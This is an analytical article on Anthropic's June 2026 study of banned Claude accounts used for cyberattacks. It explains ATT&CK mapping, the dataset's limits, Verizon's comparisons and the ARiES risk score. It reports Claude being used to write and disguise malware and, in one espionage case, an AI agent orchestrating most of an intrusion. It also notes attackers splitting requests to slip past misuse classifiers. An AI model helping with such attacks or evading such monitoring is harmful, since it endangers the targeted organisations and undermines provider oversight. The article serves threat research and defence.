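# Anthropic's June 2026 study of AI-enabled cyberattacks

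## What Anthropic published, and the terms needed to read it

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, published a study of people who had used Claude to prepare or carry out cyberattacks. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each account's use of Claude to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

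Some of the results had come out two weeks earlier, on 19 May 2026, in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest edition of the telecommunications company's annual survey, usually known as the DBIR. Police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers supply the survey's data, and Anthropic supplied eleven months of account records for this edition. The incidents in the 2026 edition took place between November 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's records begin in March 2025 and run into 2026. Verizon added in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that its own data predate the latest frontier models.

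Anthropic's fuller account followed on 3 June, with a twelfth month of data. Anthropic published it as a short news post, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), and a longer report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The longer report is on the website of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what malicious users could do with advanced models. Anthropic also released the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, an interactive chart that shows the kinds of misuse it observed and where they fall in MITRE's catalogue.

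Anthropic draws three conclusions:

- AI is making attackers more dangerous, because they now use it in the later and more complex stages of their operations.
- Attacks are becoming more autonomous, and because AI can chain many parts of an attack together, the old ways of telling a high-risk attacker from a low-risk one work less well.
- ATT&CK does not fully capture the tools and activities that make AI-enabled attackers so dangerous.

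Anthropic's wording is stronger in some places than in others. Anthropic writes in the news post that attacks "are becoming more autonomous", while Guru and colleagues forecast that scaffolding (the software around a model, explained below) "will make it possible" for attacks to be far more autonomous. Their main illustration is a single espionage campaign. Anthropic also makes a stronger claim about the danger of attackers in the news post's list of conclusions than further down, where it describes its evidence as "consistent with" AI helping to raise the threat level. It is fairer to test the data against the weaker wording.

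### How an intrusion unfolds

All three conclusions depend on the idea that an attack has stages. To illustrate them, suppose a gang wants the customer records of a mid-sized furniture maker, either to sell them or to demand money for keeping them private.

The gang first reads the company's website and its employees' public profiles to learn who keeps the books and which timber merchant sends the invoices. Security specialists call this reconnaissance. Next the gang prepares what it will need, including a harmful program that can give it control of somebody else's computer. In ATT&CK this is resource development. The gang then emails the bookkeeper, posing as the timber merchant. When the bookkeeper opens the attached invoice, the gang gets a way in, which is called initial access.

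The customer records are not on the bookkeeper's computer, so the gang has to find out what else is on the network and which user accounts exist (discovery). It needs somebody's password (credential access), preferably for an account with more rights than the bookkeeper's (privilege escalation), which it uses to move to the machine that holds the records (lateral movement). Throughout, it tries to avoid being noticed by security software (defense evasion) and to keep a way back in if it loses its first foothold (persistence). Finally, it gathers the records (collection) and copies them out (exfiltration). It may also lock the company's files to halt the business until somebody pays, and this kind of damage is called impact.

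Everything after the bookkeeper opens the attachment is post-compromise activity. Before that, the gang can take its time writing a false invoice, throw away bad drafts and send the good one to a hundred other companies. Inside the network, it encounters unfamiliar machines and has to decide what to do next based on what it has just found. Anthropic describes such work as operationally demanding, meaning that it takes significant time, oversight or decisions made on the spot. Until recently it also took a person who knew how to do it. So if attackers are handing this work to an AI model, that matters more than if they are using the model to polish emails. Much of the study is an attempt to find out how many attackers are handing it over.

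### Reading ATT&CK

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 as part of a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside company networks. It has since become a shared vocabulary for people who defend networks and people who test them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define its main levels simply. A tactic is the "why" of an action, the goal that the attacker has at that moment. A technique is the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is what one particular attacker actually did. Two moments from the furniture case fit the levels like this:

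| Level | Getting in | Looking around |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Initial access | Discovery |
| Technique | Phishing, or tricking somebody with a message | Account discovery, or finding out which user accounts exist |
| Sub-technique | A message to a chosen person with a harmful attachment | Finding the organisation's email accounts |
| Procedure | The false timber invoice sent to the bookkeeper | The gang's search of the furniture maker's staff address list |

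The usual ATT&CK chart shows tactics as columns, with techniques listed under each. Each technique has a number (phishing is T1566), and a sub-technique adds more digits. The shared numbers let companies compare what they saw without first agreeing on terms. Anthropic emphasises behaviour that has no number because an analyst who labels an attack only with ATT&CK entries cannot record it.

MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year, and Anthropic used version 18, from October 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the part of that version covering ordinary company networks and cloud services has 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. A smaller part for mobile devices has 77 techniques and 47 sub-techniques. Guru and colleagues use these terms loosely, reporting 482 distinct "techniques" in one passage and 482 "sub-techniques" in another. Version 18 has fewer than 482 techniques,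 even with the mobile ones added, so the figure must include sub-techniques and most likely mixes the two levels.

MITRE treats its tactics as unordered and points out that a single intrusion may not involve all of them, since an attacker's goals change along the way. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, has a different model, the "kill chain", which does put the stages in a fixed sequence. Anthropic uses both, labelling actions with ATT&CK and then describing stages as "early" or "late" as if the tactics came in a fixed order. This is harmless for most of the furniture case, since an attacker has to find records before copying them out. It works less well for defense evasion, which can happen at different points in an attack. Disguising a harmful program before sending it and switching off security software inside the network both count as defense evasion, but the first happens before the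 gang has attacked anybody.

MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public reports about real incidents, many of which start from the traces that intruders leave behind. Anthropic instead sees what people ask Claude to do. If the furniture gang used Claude, the company could see it asking for a convincing invoice or for help with a program that would not run, but might never learn whether the bookkeeper opened the attachment. An investigator called in by the furniture maker would know that at once, but would probably have no idea that an AI model had been involved. When the study lists an account under a technique, it means that somebody used Claude for that kind of action, whether or not there was a victim.

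### Chat, API, Claude Code and agents

People can use Claude in three ways that matter here. The most familiar is the chat interface at Claude.ai, where a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A member of the gang might ask Claude to improve the English in the false invoice, then paste the result into an email.

The API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to Claude and receive answers without a person typing each one. The same few lines of code can request one invoice or five thousand. Businesses use the API to build Claude into their own products.

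Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes Claude Code as an "agentic coding tool that lives in your terminal". The terminal is the window in which a user types commands directly to the computer. Claude Code can work on the computer's files and run commands itself, whereas the chat interface returns text for the user to try out. One person can use all three, as a malware developer in that report did.

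"Agentic" describes a model working as an agent, which means it acts in a loop to reach a goal someone has given it. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, and the software around it carries out the action and returns the result. The model uses that result to pick the next action, and continues until it reaches the goal, gets stuck or stops to ask a question. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes agents as chaining tasks together and making decisions with only occasional human input. A member of the furniture gang could in principle give an agent the goal and check on it now and then, instead of applying each of a chatbot's answers in the network himself and reporting each result back.

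Scaffolding is the software that makes the loop possible. A language model by itself only produces text, so other software has to carry out an instruction such as "open this file". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the system that takes in inputs, manages the model's use of tools and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates the two terms. There, the harness calls the model and determines when to stop, and the scaffold is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tools. Guru and colleagues use "scaffolding" most broadly, for all the code, architecture and tools around the model.

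Claude Code is a scaffold, as Anthropic says, so anyone who opens it has a working agent without building anything. The scaffolding that worries Guru and colleagues is a further layer that some attackers add to pass the results of one stage of an attack to the next and keep the model going with little supervision. The researchers call the outcome agentic orchestration, in which an AI agent links the stages together, carries them out and decides what comes next. One Claude Code user may therefore be asking for help with a stubborn piece of code while another has built a system to run most of an intrusion.

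### From selected cases to a count

Before June 2026 Anthropic had mostly described misuse of Claude one case at a time. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* came out on 23 April 2025, though its full title includes "March". It presents four cases, including a commercial influence operation that ran more than a hundred social media accounts and a beginner who built malware beyond his skill. The longer August report focused on an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. It also covered North Korean workers who held remote jobs under false identities and a criminal who sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files, for $400 to $1,200. The November report covered only the espionage campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the work.

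Reports of this kind can show that something happens, but they are poor evidence of how often, because their authors choose striking cases. Anthropic has been inconsistent about how representative its cases are. In the spring of 2025, it called its four cases representative of broader patterns and, in the same paragraph, said it had picked them because they clearly illustrated emerging trends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared three months after the study and continues the series, states more plainly that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

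In its August 2025 report, Anthropic concluded from a single extortion operation that the usual link between an attacker's skill and the complexity of the attack no longer held, and that defenders needed new frameworks for judging threats. These are roughly two of the three conclusions of the June 2026 study. They may well have been right, but one case cannot establish a general claim about skill and complexity. With the June study's 832 accounts, it is at least possible to check whether the two go together. The August report also describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude in 12 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. Readers in 2025 could not tell whether that was unusual, because Anthropic had published no figure for an ordinary attacker.

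A count includes ordinary attackers. It also lets readers compare one half of the year with the other, which they could not do from a handful of hand-picked stories. But it loses detail, because the table records the furniture maker, the bookkeeper and whether the gang ever got its money as only a few ticks. The sample is also still selective. Anthropic banned more accounts in those twelve months than it analysed, and the 832 it analysed are the ones it knew enough about to map.

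## How banned accounts were turned into a dataset

Anthropic turned accounts that looked suspicious into a table of ATT&CK labels. Guru and colleagues describe most of the steps in one paragraph, so some of the detail has to come from Anthropic's other publications.

### From a suspicious account to a list of labels

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its automated detection relies on "classifiers", which are Claude models instructed or trained to recognise one type of violation each. Several can monitor the same conversation at once, as it happens. That report covers the Claude.ai chat service, and detection in Claude Code or the API may work somewhat differently.

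Anthropic then banned the accounts for breaking the cyber activity rules in its Usage Policy. Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and reversed 1,700 of them (Anthropic, 2026). A security tester with a client's permission to attack its network may ask for much the same help as a criminal, so Anthropic could ban a tester by mistake. Mistakes are probably rarer among the 832 accounts than among bans in general, because Anthropic then kept only accounts whose malicious activity it could describe in some detail.

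For each remaining account, Anthropic summarized what it had observed, then picked out the actions in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. A summary for the furniture gang might record that the user wanted a convincing supplier's invoice, a program for controlling someone else's computer and a list of the company's email accounts. These would be labeled phishing, malware development and account discovery. The labels are therefore based on summaries rather than directly on the conversations. Guru and colleagues do not say whether people or a model wrote the summaries and chose the labels. They do say Claude graded each user's technical skill for the risk score, so a model may well have helped with the summaries and labels too.

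According to MITRE's *Version History*, the version of ATT&CK that Anthropic used came out on 28 October 2025, almost eight months after the study period began. Anthropic must therefore have labelled or relabelled the earlier accounts some time after banning them. One advantage is that changes to ATT&CK can't be mistaken for changes in attackers' behaviour.

### Accounts, observations and techniques

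The procedure produced 13,873 observations from the 832 accounts, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Suppose the furniture gang's account contributes the three actions above, and a second gang's account contributes only a request for malware. The dataset then has two accounts and four observations, but only three techniques, because both gangs wanted malware. Malware development appears in 100% of the accounts but makes up 50% of the observations. The two percentages also differ in the real data, where lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations.

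The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average about 16.7 per account. Guru and colleagues report a median of 16 distinct techniques per account. These two figures need not be close. If Anthropic had recorded every request separately, a user who spent three months improving one piece of malware could have hundreds of observations under a single technique.

Anthropic reports in its news post that the least-skilled users averaged about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20. If the users in between fall within that range, very few of the average 16.7 observations per user can be repeats of the same technique. An observation therefore probably means something like "this technique appears in this account's summary". If so, a person who asked for malware once counts the same as one who asked every day, and the 13,873 observations are a poor guide to how much malicious work Claude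 did.

The figure of 482 most likely includes both techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE's totals for company networks, cloud services and mobile devices add up to 815 techniques and sub-techniques, so the accounts covered about 59% of them.

A single observation was enough for a tactic to count as covered, so the finding that all 14 ATT&CK tactics appeared is weaker than it may sound. All 13,873 observations necessarily fit ATT&CK, because an action with no entry there could not become an observation.

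### The smaller set in Verizon's report

The earlier results that Verizon published cover 793 accounts. Anthropic chose these accounts in the same way, requiring enough information about each user's behaviour, and labelled them itself, so Verizon's results are not an independent check on the full study.

| | Verizon | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Months of data, according to Anthropic | 11 | 12 |
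| Accounts | 793 | 832 |
| Average accounts per month | 72 | 69 |
| Median techniques per account | About 15 | 16 |

The twelfth month added only 39 accounts, a little over half the earlier monthly average. Verizon dates its data from March 2025 to February 2026. That could also mean twelve calendar months, but the average would still be 66 accounts a month.

Neither company explains the drop. Anthropic may have banned fewer people that month, or it may not have had time to document the latest cases well enough to include them. The last period may have been shorter than a full month. Anthropic may also have removed some of the original 793 accounts when it rechecked the data, in which case more than 39 were new. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without monthly counts.

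Anthropic chose the accounts for their detail, so they cannot establish Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, though the claim may be true. The one monthly comparison readers can make themselves suggests a decline, but it is too weak to establish one.

Verizon's chart of how common the observed techniques are in known malware has a sample size of 9,897, which is also hard to reconcile with the full study. If those were all the observations from the 793 accounts, the 39 extra accounts in the full study would have had to supply the other 3,976, or about 102 each. That is hardly plausible, since Verizon describes users with 40 or 50 techniques as extreme cases. Either the chart leaves out some observations or Anthropic changed its labelling between the two reports.

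### What drops out along the way

The dataset includes only attackers Anthropic noticed and banned. People who ask bluntly for ransomware are presumably easier to catch than people who break a job into harmless-looking pieces, so the dataset probably has too few careful attackers. Detection also improved during the year, which makes comparisons over time harder.

The requirement for detail may also skew the results toward accounts that were used for longer. If Anthropic closes an account after its first suspicious request, there is little to summarise and the account is unlikely to qualify. Accounts used for weeks contain much more activity to label, so the median of 16 techniques is probably higher than the median for everyone Anthropic banned for cyber misuse.

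Summarizing and labeling also introduce errors. A longer summary gives an analyst more to label, and two analysts might put the same action under different techniques. If one label in twenty were wrong, about 690 observations would be mislabeled. That would hardly affect the findings about a very common use such as malware development. But lateral movement has only about 100 observations in the whole dataset, so a few dozen mistakes there could considerably change the findings about it.

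An account also need not be one person. One person may open several accounts, and several people may share one, so a list of accounts can't show that Verizon is right to call its 793 accounts "unique threat actors". In a later report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity of that kind can appear under the account of the company whose keys were stolen.

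The dataset also leaves out attackers who never used Claude. Some use other companies' models, and others use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, point out that no provider is watching when an attacker runs an open-weight model. They expect better safeguards at companies like Anthropic to push some attackers toward these models. They are right about the lack of visibility, though they work for Vectra, which sells tools for detecting intruders inside networks, and so have a commercial interest in arguing that defenders should not rely on AI providers.

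People also choose different services for different jobs. Four-fifths of the accounts in the study used Claude Code, so it is unsurprising that many of their users wanted help with programming. A company that sells voice cloning would probably see more impersonation and less malware. Verizon tries to combine data from several suppliers when it studies such questions, but Anthropic was its only source for attackers' conversations with an AI model.

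### A request is not a break-in

Verizon explains that Anthropic counted users who had Claude write code for a technique as well as users who had Claude carry out the technique as an agent. A program that was never used against a victim can therefore get the same label as an action inside somebody's network. Guru and colleagues do not say how they treated requests that Claude refused.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge the gap between preparing an attack and carrying it out. In a note on their scoring formula, they give the example of a user who clearly means harm and builds working malware with Claude, although Anthropic has no evidence that anybody deployed it. They want such a user to receive a substantial score because the purpose is to catch people before they attack. This is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it means readers cannot treat the accounts as a list of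 attacks.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of gaining entry that Verizon found in Anthropic's data, but the share of breaches in Verizon's own records that began with phishing has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may be helping people write phishing messages without making them more successful against organisations, though it adds that its records would miss fraud against individuals.

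### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not published the number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse during the study period, so readers cannot tell whether the 832 accounts are most of the cyber cases or a small fraction of them. Its half-yearly totals cover every kind of violation, including breaches of its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the following six months, and 11.4 million for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

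Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for the labels either. A simple check would be to have two people separately label the same hundred summaries and report how often they agreed. Outsiders can't do this check because Anthropic has released neither the summaries nor a table with one row per account.

Anthropic says it anonymised the data to prevent readers from identifying the actors. That is a good reason to withhold the summaries, which could also expose victims or show attackers what gave them away. It is less convincing for the total number of cyber bans, the monthly counts or an error rate, since none of these would identify anybody.

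### Whom the percentages describe

The study's percentages are shares of these 832 accounts. For example, 67.3% of them, or 560, used AI to write malware. That figure does not measure how common this was among all the accounts Anthropic banned, or among attackers worldwide. A larger sample chosen in the same way would not fix this, because it would leave out the same people.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns about a similar mistake. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches that Verizon studied, but this does not mean that a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure applies only to organisations that had already been breached, and only if somebody detected the breach and it reached Verizon's records. Anthropic's percentages similarly apply only to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and banned, and knew enough about to fill in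 the table.

The raw counts are more reliable, because any accounts that Anthropic missed or left out would only increase them. If the labels are right, at least 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware in about a year.

People tend to leave out the conditions when they summarise the results. On its page of key findings, Verizon describes what "the median threat actor" did with AI but doesn't mention there that the figure comes from accounts banned by one company. Cardiet and colleagues go further, saying in a heading that attackers mostly use AI to get in "and it is working", although Anthropic's table does not record whether anybody got in.

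## What the attackers used Claude for

Of the 832 banned accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, ATT&CK's term for making the tools for an attack rather than buying or stealing them. All but 14 of those accounts were developing malware. The table shows the main uses that Guru and colleagues report, as shares of accounts. They publish exact counts for only three of these uses, and the counts marked "about" are calculated from their percentages.

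| Use | Accounts | Share | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defense evasion | about 702 | 84.4% | Hiding from security software or disabling it |
| Developing capabilities | 574 | 69% | Making the tools for an attack |
| Developing malware | 560 | 67.3% | Writing or improving harmful programs |
| Concealing files or code | about 538 | 64.7% | Disguising a program so that security software does not recognise it |
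| Collecting local data | about 465 | 55.9% | Gathering files from a computer the attacker has broken into |
| Impairing defenses | about 457 | about 55% | Switching off, bypassing or tampering with security software |
| Process injection | about 252 | 30.3% | Running harmful code inside a legitimate program, where it attracts less notice |
| Lateral movement | 54 | 6.5% | Moving from one computer to others on the same network |

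One account usually appears in several rows, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts combined any two uses, but the totals set a minimum. The counts for malware development and concealment add up to about 1,098, and the study covers only 832 accounts, so at least 266 must have done both. The real number is probably much higher, because people who write malware have an obvious reason to disguise it. The furniture gang, for example, needs a program that the security software on the bookkeeper's computer won't delete.

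Some of these users may have had no interest in breaking into companies. Guru and colleagues' examples of what people built include code that runs inside legitimate programs, ways to stop websites from recognising a browser, and tools for managing many accounts automatically. The last two are more useful to someone running hundreds of fake accounts than to a gang that has broken into a company's network. The published figures do not separate users running fake accounts from those breaking into companies.

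Defense evasion leads the other tactics partly because of how MITRE's catalogue is structured. MITRE lists 64 techniques under it, more than a fifth of the whole catalogue including the mobile part, so an action is more likely to fall there than under a tactic with few entries. Anthropic observed 32 of the 64, 25 for company networks and cloud services and 7 for mobile devices. Mobile devices hardly appear otherwise, as Guru and colleagues placed 99% of all observations in the part for networks and cloud services. But the number of entries cannot explain why single techniques, such as concealing code, appear in well over half of the accounts. Getting past security software was clearly one of the main things people wanted to do.

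### Few accounts used Claude to move around a network

Lateral movement was among the least common tactics, at 0.7% of the 13,873 observations, along with privilege escalation at 2.4% and exfiltration and impact at 2.8% each. Together the four account for 8.7%, or about 1,200 observations, which is less than defense evasion alone. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it for remote services, the usual way to log in to one computer from another.

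Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack and less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find. The 8.7% figure only partly supports this, because those four tactics exclude discovery, credential access and collection, which also take place inside the network. More than half of the accounts used Claude for one form of collection.

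The two findings are consistent because a label does not show whether or when anyone used what Claude produced. If the furniture gang asks for a program to search the bookkeeper's computer for spreadsheets, the request counts as collection, a late-stage tactic, even if the gang makes it weeks before sending the false invoice. More than half of the accounts were therefore at least preparing to take files from someone's computer, and an unknown number of them took files.

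Cardiet and colleagues instead describe this technique as pulling data from the attacker's own systems. This is a misreading, because the "local system" in ATT&CK is the compromised one, and Guru and colleagues themselves write of harvesting data from compromised systems.

Attackers who gather files normally want to copy them out, but about 465 accounts collected local data, while exfiltration has only about 390 observations in total. At least 70 accounts must therefore have used Claude to gather files without any recorded help in copying them out. These attackers may have had another way to do it, or Anthropic may have banned them first. One program may also have done both jobs, with only one mentioned in the summary.

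The study may understate how common privilege escalation was. MITRE lists process injection under both defense evasion and privilege escalation, since code running inside another program can gain that program's rights. About 252 accounts (30.3%) used Claude for process injection, but Guru and colleagues report that only 22.5% of accounts used it for "privilege escalation and impact stages". It is unclear whether 22.5% applies to each tactic or to the two combined. Anthropic most likely counted process injection only as defense evasion. Counting it under both tactics would raise privilege escalation from 2.4% of observations to only about 4%.

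Guru and colleagues also name four staples of real intrusions that were scarce in their data, without giving figures for them:

- Attacks on Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their list of users, computers and access rights.
- Attacks on Kerberos tickets, the digital passes that let somebody who has logged in once use other services on the network.
- Manipulation of cloud infrastructure, meaning the computers and storage that companies rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
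- Container escape, or breaking out of the sealed compartment in which a program runs and reaching the machine underneath.

The cloud is the most surprising absence. Red Canary, a security company that watches for intruders on its customers' systems, ranks the misuse of cloud accounts as the top technique of 2025 in its *2026 threat detection report* (2026). The contrast makes more sense if many attackers simply log in, since an intruder with a working password has little reason to ask a model for a program. Verizon found that many of the year's widely reported breaches at cloud suppliers resulted from weak login protection or from accounts with more rights than they needed.

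### Why preparation dominates

Attackers used Claude mainly to prepare, probably in part because preparation is what Claude does best. A harmful program is self-contained, so a user can describe it, test it on his own computer and come back with error messages as often as necessary. He cannot experiment this freely inside a stranger's network, where a clumsy command may alert the people who run it. Even the users with the widest range of requests, who sought help with 40 or 50 techniques over several sessions, treated Claude as "a co-developer across the full attack chain", in Verizon's description.

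Attackers can also do much of the later work without a model. In the intrusions that Verizon classes as more complex, the use of legitimate remote management software, which companies install so that their technicians can control computers from afar, grew by 240% in a year. An intruder who takes over such software can use it to control the victim's machines. Brokers who specialise in breaking in typically charge around $700 for access through an ordinary account and around $1,300 for an administrator's account, which spares the buyer privilege escalation. Criminals can also rent ransomware, which may be one reason why impact makes up so little of Anthropic's data when nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's records involved ransomware.

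The way Anthropic finds and bans accounts could produce the same pattern even if attackers used Claude equally at every stage. System administrators list the user accounts on a network and log in to other machines every day, so an attacker who used Claude only for those tasks might never enter the dataset.

Bans also skew the data towards the early stages of an attack. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still building malware, Anthropic's records will show only the preparation, even if the owner continues with another company's model or without one. The skew will grow as Anthropic gets better at catching people early. Anthropic could test for it by comparing accounts it banned within days with accounts that lasted for weeks, but it has not published such a comparison.

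Many attacks never get past the first stages. A gang can write a hundred invoices for every network it enters, so a complete record of criminals' work, with or without AI, would also contain more preparation than lateral movement. Because the study has no comparison group of attackers who worked without Claude, it cannot show whether 6.5% is a low share for lateral movement or roughly what one would expect.

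Poor visibility in the ordinary sense is a weaker explanation. When an attacker runs Claude as an agent inside a network, the commands and their results pass through the model, so Anthropic can see more of the attack than if the user had only asked for code. This is why so much detail emerged about the espionage campaign of November 2025. The investigators whom victims call in see less of attackers' AI use. *The Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that much of this use takes place on attackers' own infrastructure, where the team cannot observe it directly. Unit 42 nevertheless judges that attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely in operations during 2025, and calls AI "a massive friction reducer".

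The counts are good evidence that many people wanted Claude's help with malware and with hiding it, but much weaker evidence that attackers had little use for AI once inside a network. The few accounts that used it there matter disproportionately because they tended to have the highest risk scores.

### How users tried to get in

To compare Anthropic's data on break-ins with its own, Verizon took the 837 observations that fell under ATT&CK's initial access tactic and sorted them into the categories it uses for real breaches. Phishing was the most common, at 44%, followed by the exploitation of vulnerabilities, or software flaws that let an attacker in, at 32%.

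These are shares of observations, and the 837 observations come from 793 accounts. Even if each phishing observation came from a different account, fewer than half of the accounts used Claude for phishing. Malware was a far more common request than phishing.

| Way in | AI-assisted observations, from Anthropic | Actual breaches, from Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | 32% | 31% |

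Phishing is far more prominent in what people asked Claude for than in how attackers got into organisations. Verizon's *Executive Summary 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts phishing's share of breaches at 16%, the same as in the previous edition. Yet a year earlier, Verizon had reported that the use of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write decently in the victim's language without fooling more people.

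That is plausible, but a steady share doesn't prove it. Verizon's incidents end in October 2025, so they overlap with only the first eight months of Anthropic's data. A share can also stay the same while the number of cases rises, if other kinds of breach rise too. Email filters may have improved enough to cancel out an advantage from AI. And if most gangs used Claude for messages they would otherwise have written themselves, it would have saved them time without changing the breach figures. Still, the 16% share makes it unlikely that successful phishing against organisations rose sharply during the first months of widespread AI use.

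Verizon worries more about the exploitation of vulnerabilities because its share of breaches rose from 20% in the previous edition to 31% in this one, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon thinks current coding assistants can build a tool that exploits a flaw, translate such a tool into another programming language or look for new flaws. In its press release, Verizon goes further and says that attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

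Anthropic's data cannot confirm that claim because they don't include how long an exploit took or whether it worked. The near match between 32% and 31% doesn't show that AI caused the rise either, because the figures measure different things and organisations gave attackers more opportunities in 2025 for reasons that need not involve AI. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Verizon, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median organisation had 16 to fix, up from 11. About 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day had been publicly registered before 2024, which gave defenders plenty of time to fix them and attackers plenty of time to learn to use them without AI.

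### Did AI bring new kinds of attack?

Verizon also asked whether attackers were using AI to carry out common techniques more efficiently or to attempt rare ones. Defenders already have ways to detect common techniques, but those defences would leave gaps if AI made rare ones easy.

To measure rarity, Verizon used another part of MITRE's catalogue, which lists known malicious programs and hacking tools and the techniques each one carries out. For each technique Anthropic had observed, Verizon counted the listed programs that use it. If dozens of programs disguise their own code, for example, that technique is common. Verizon classed a technique as rare if one program or none used it.

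This analysis covered 9,897 observations. In the median observation, the user wanted help with something that 55 known programs already did. The techniques with the most existing programs included disguising files and removing traces of an intrusion. Rare techniques made up less than 2.5% of the observations. Those that stood out to Verizon included hiding in the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, and an unusual form of process injection.

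The median is taken across observations, so techniques that appear more often count more. Suppose Anthropic had recorded five observations: three of a technique with 100 known programs, one of a technique with 20, and one of a technique with none. The median observation would have 100 known programs, even though the median of the three techniques is 20 and one of the three is rare. A median of 55 therefore shows that people mostly asked for common techniques, but they may also have asked for rare ones. With nearly 10,000 observations, even 2% is about 200 cases.

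The number of known programs is also a rough measure of how common a technique is. MITRE's list includes only programs that researchers have found and published. Some common techniques need little software, such as reading a company's website to learn who keeps the books. That may be why Verizon's summary describes the sample as "AI-assisted malware observations", which suggests that the sample left out actions that malware does not perform. Leaving them out would also explain why the sample is puzzlingly small.

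A more basic limit is that this method could not have identified new techniques. If Claude had helped the furniture gang hide its program in a way nobody had used before, an analyst would probably have filed it under concealing files or code, a category that already covers many known programs, and the data would not show that it was new. An invention that fitted no entry in the catalogue would be missing from the data. Verizon acknowledges this and says that "rare" here means uncommon or difficult within the existing catalogue. To look for new techniques, somebody would have to read the summaries, or the code itself, and record whatever did not fit. Neither company reports having done so.

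Verizon concludes that AI's main effect at present is operational. It automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and has not yet opened up new or rare kinds of attack. Verizon therefore thinks organisations do not need to reinvent their defences, but must keep them in pace with faster and more adaptable attackers. The figures support the first point better than the second, because they show many familiar techniques but don't measure the speed of attacks.

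A technique that MITRE already knows can still be new to the person using it. Fifty-five known programs are little help to somebody who cannot find, understand or adapt them. The beginner whom Anthropic described in 2025 built malware beyond his own skill, and he did not need to invent anything to become more dangerous. Verizon notes that many organisations cannot afford adequate security, which specialists call living below the security poverty line, and that cheap, mass-produced versions of simple attacks could widen the gap between them and better-protected ones. Familiar malware can still harm a small furniture maker that has never been able to defend itself against it.

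Verizon also warned that its assessment "might be obsolete" by the time the report came out. In February 2026 it wrote a passage on using AI to find software flaws, then had to update it before publication in May because, it said, new models were quickly making the subject less theoretical. Guru and colleagues also say that their data show how attackers misuse generally available models. They distinguish these from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that they say approaches the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

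## How accounts were scored for risk, and what went with a high score

ATT&CK labels show what each account's owner wanted from Claude, but a hobbyist's first attempt at malware gets the same label as a professional's. To rank the accounts by risk, Anthropic devised the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. The 832 accounts averaged 46.8 out of 100. Anthropic relies on the score to argue that attackers are becoming more dangerous, and that an attacker's skill and range of techniques are now poor predictors of how dangerous they are.

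### What goes into the score

Guru and colleagues add up three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence signals and attempts to evade detection | Claude grades skill; Anthropic does not say who grades the rest |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How much the model can help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is | Anthropic does not say |
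| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation | Safety classifiers and investigators |

Some of these names are misleading. "Vulnerability" here refers to what Claude can do for the attacker, not to a weakness in the target, as it usually does in security. If the furniture maker's network had many security flaws, the gang would get no extra points for vulnerability. "Evading detection" most likely means hiding from Anthropic, not from the victim's security software. ATT&CK covers the latter under defense evasion. Anthropic does not define the intelligence signals, though a link to a known criminal group would presumably count.

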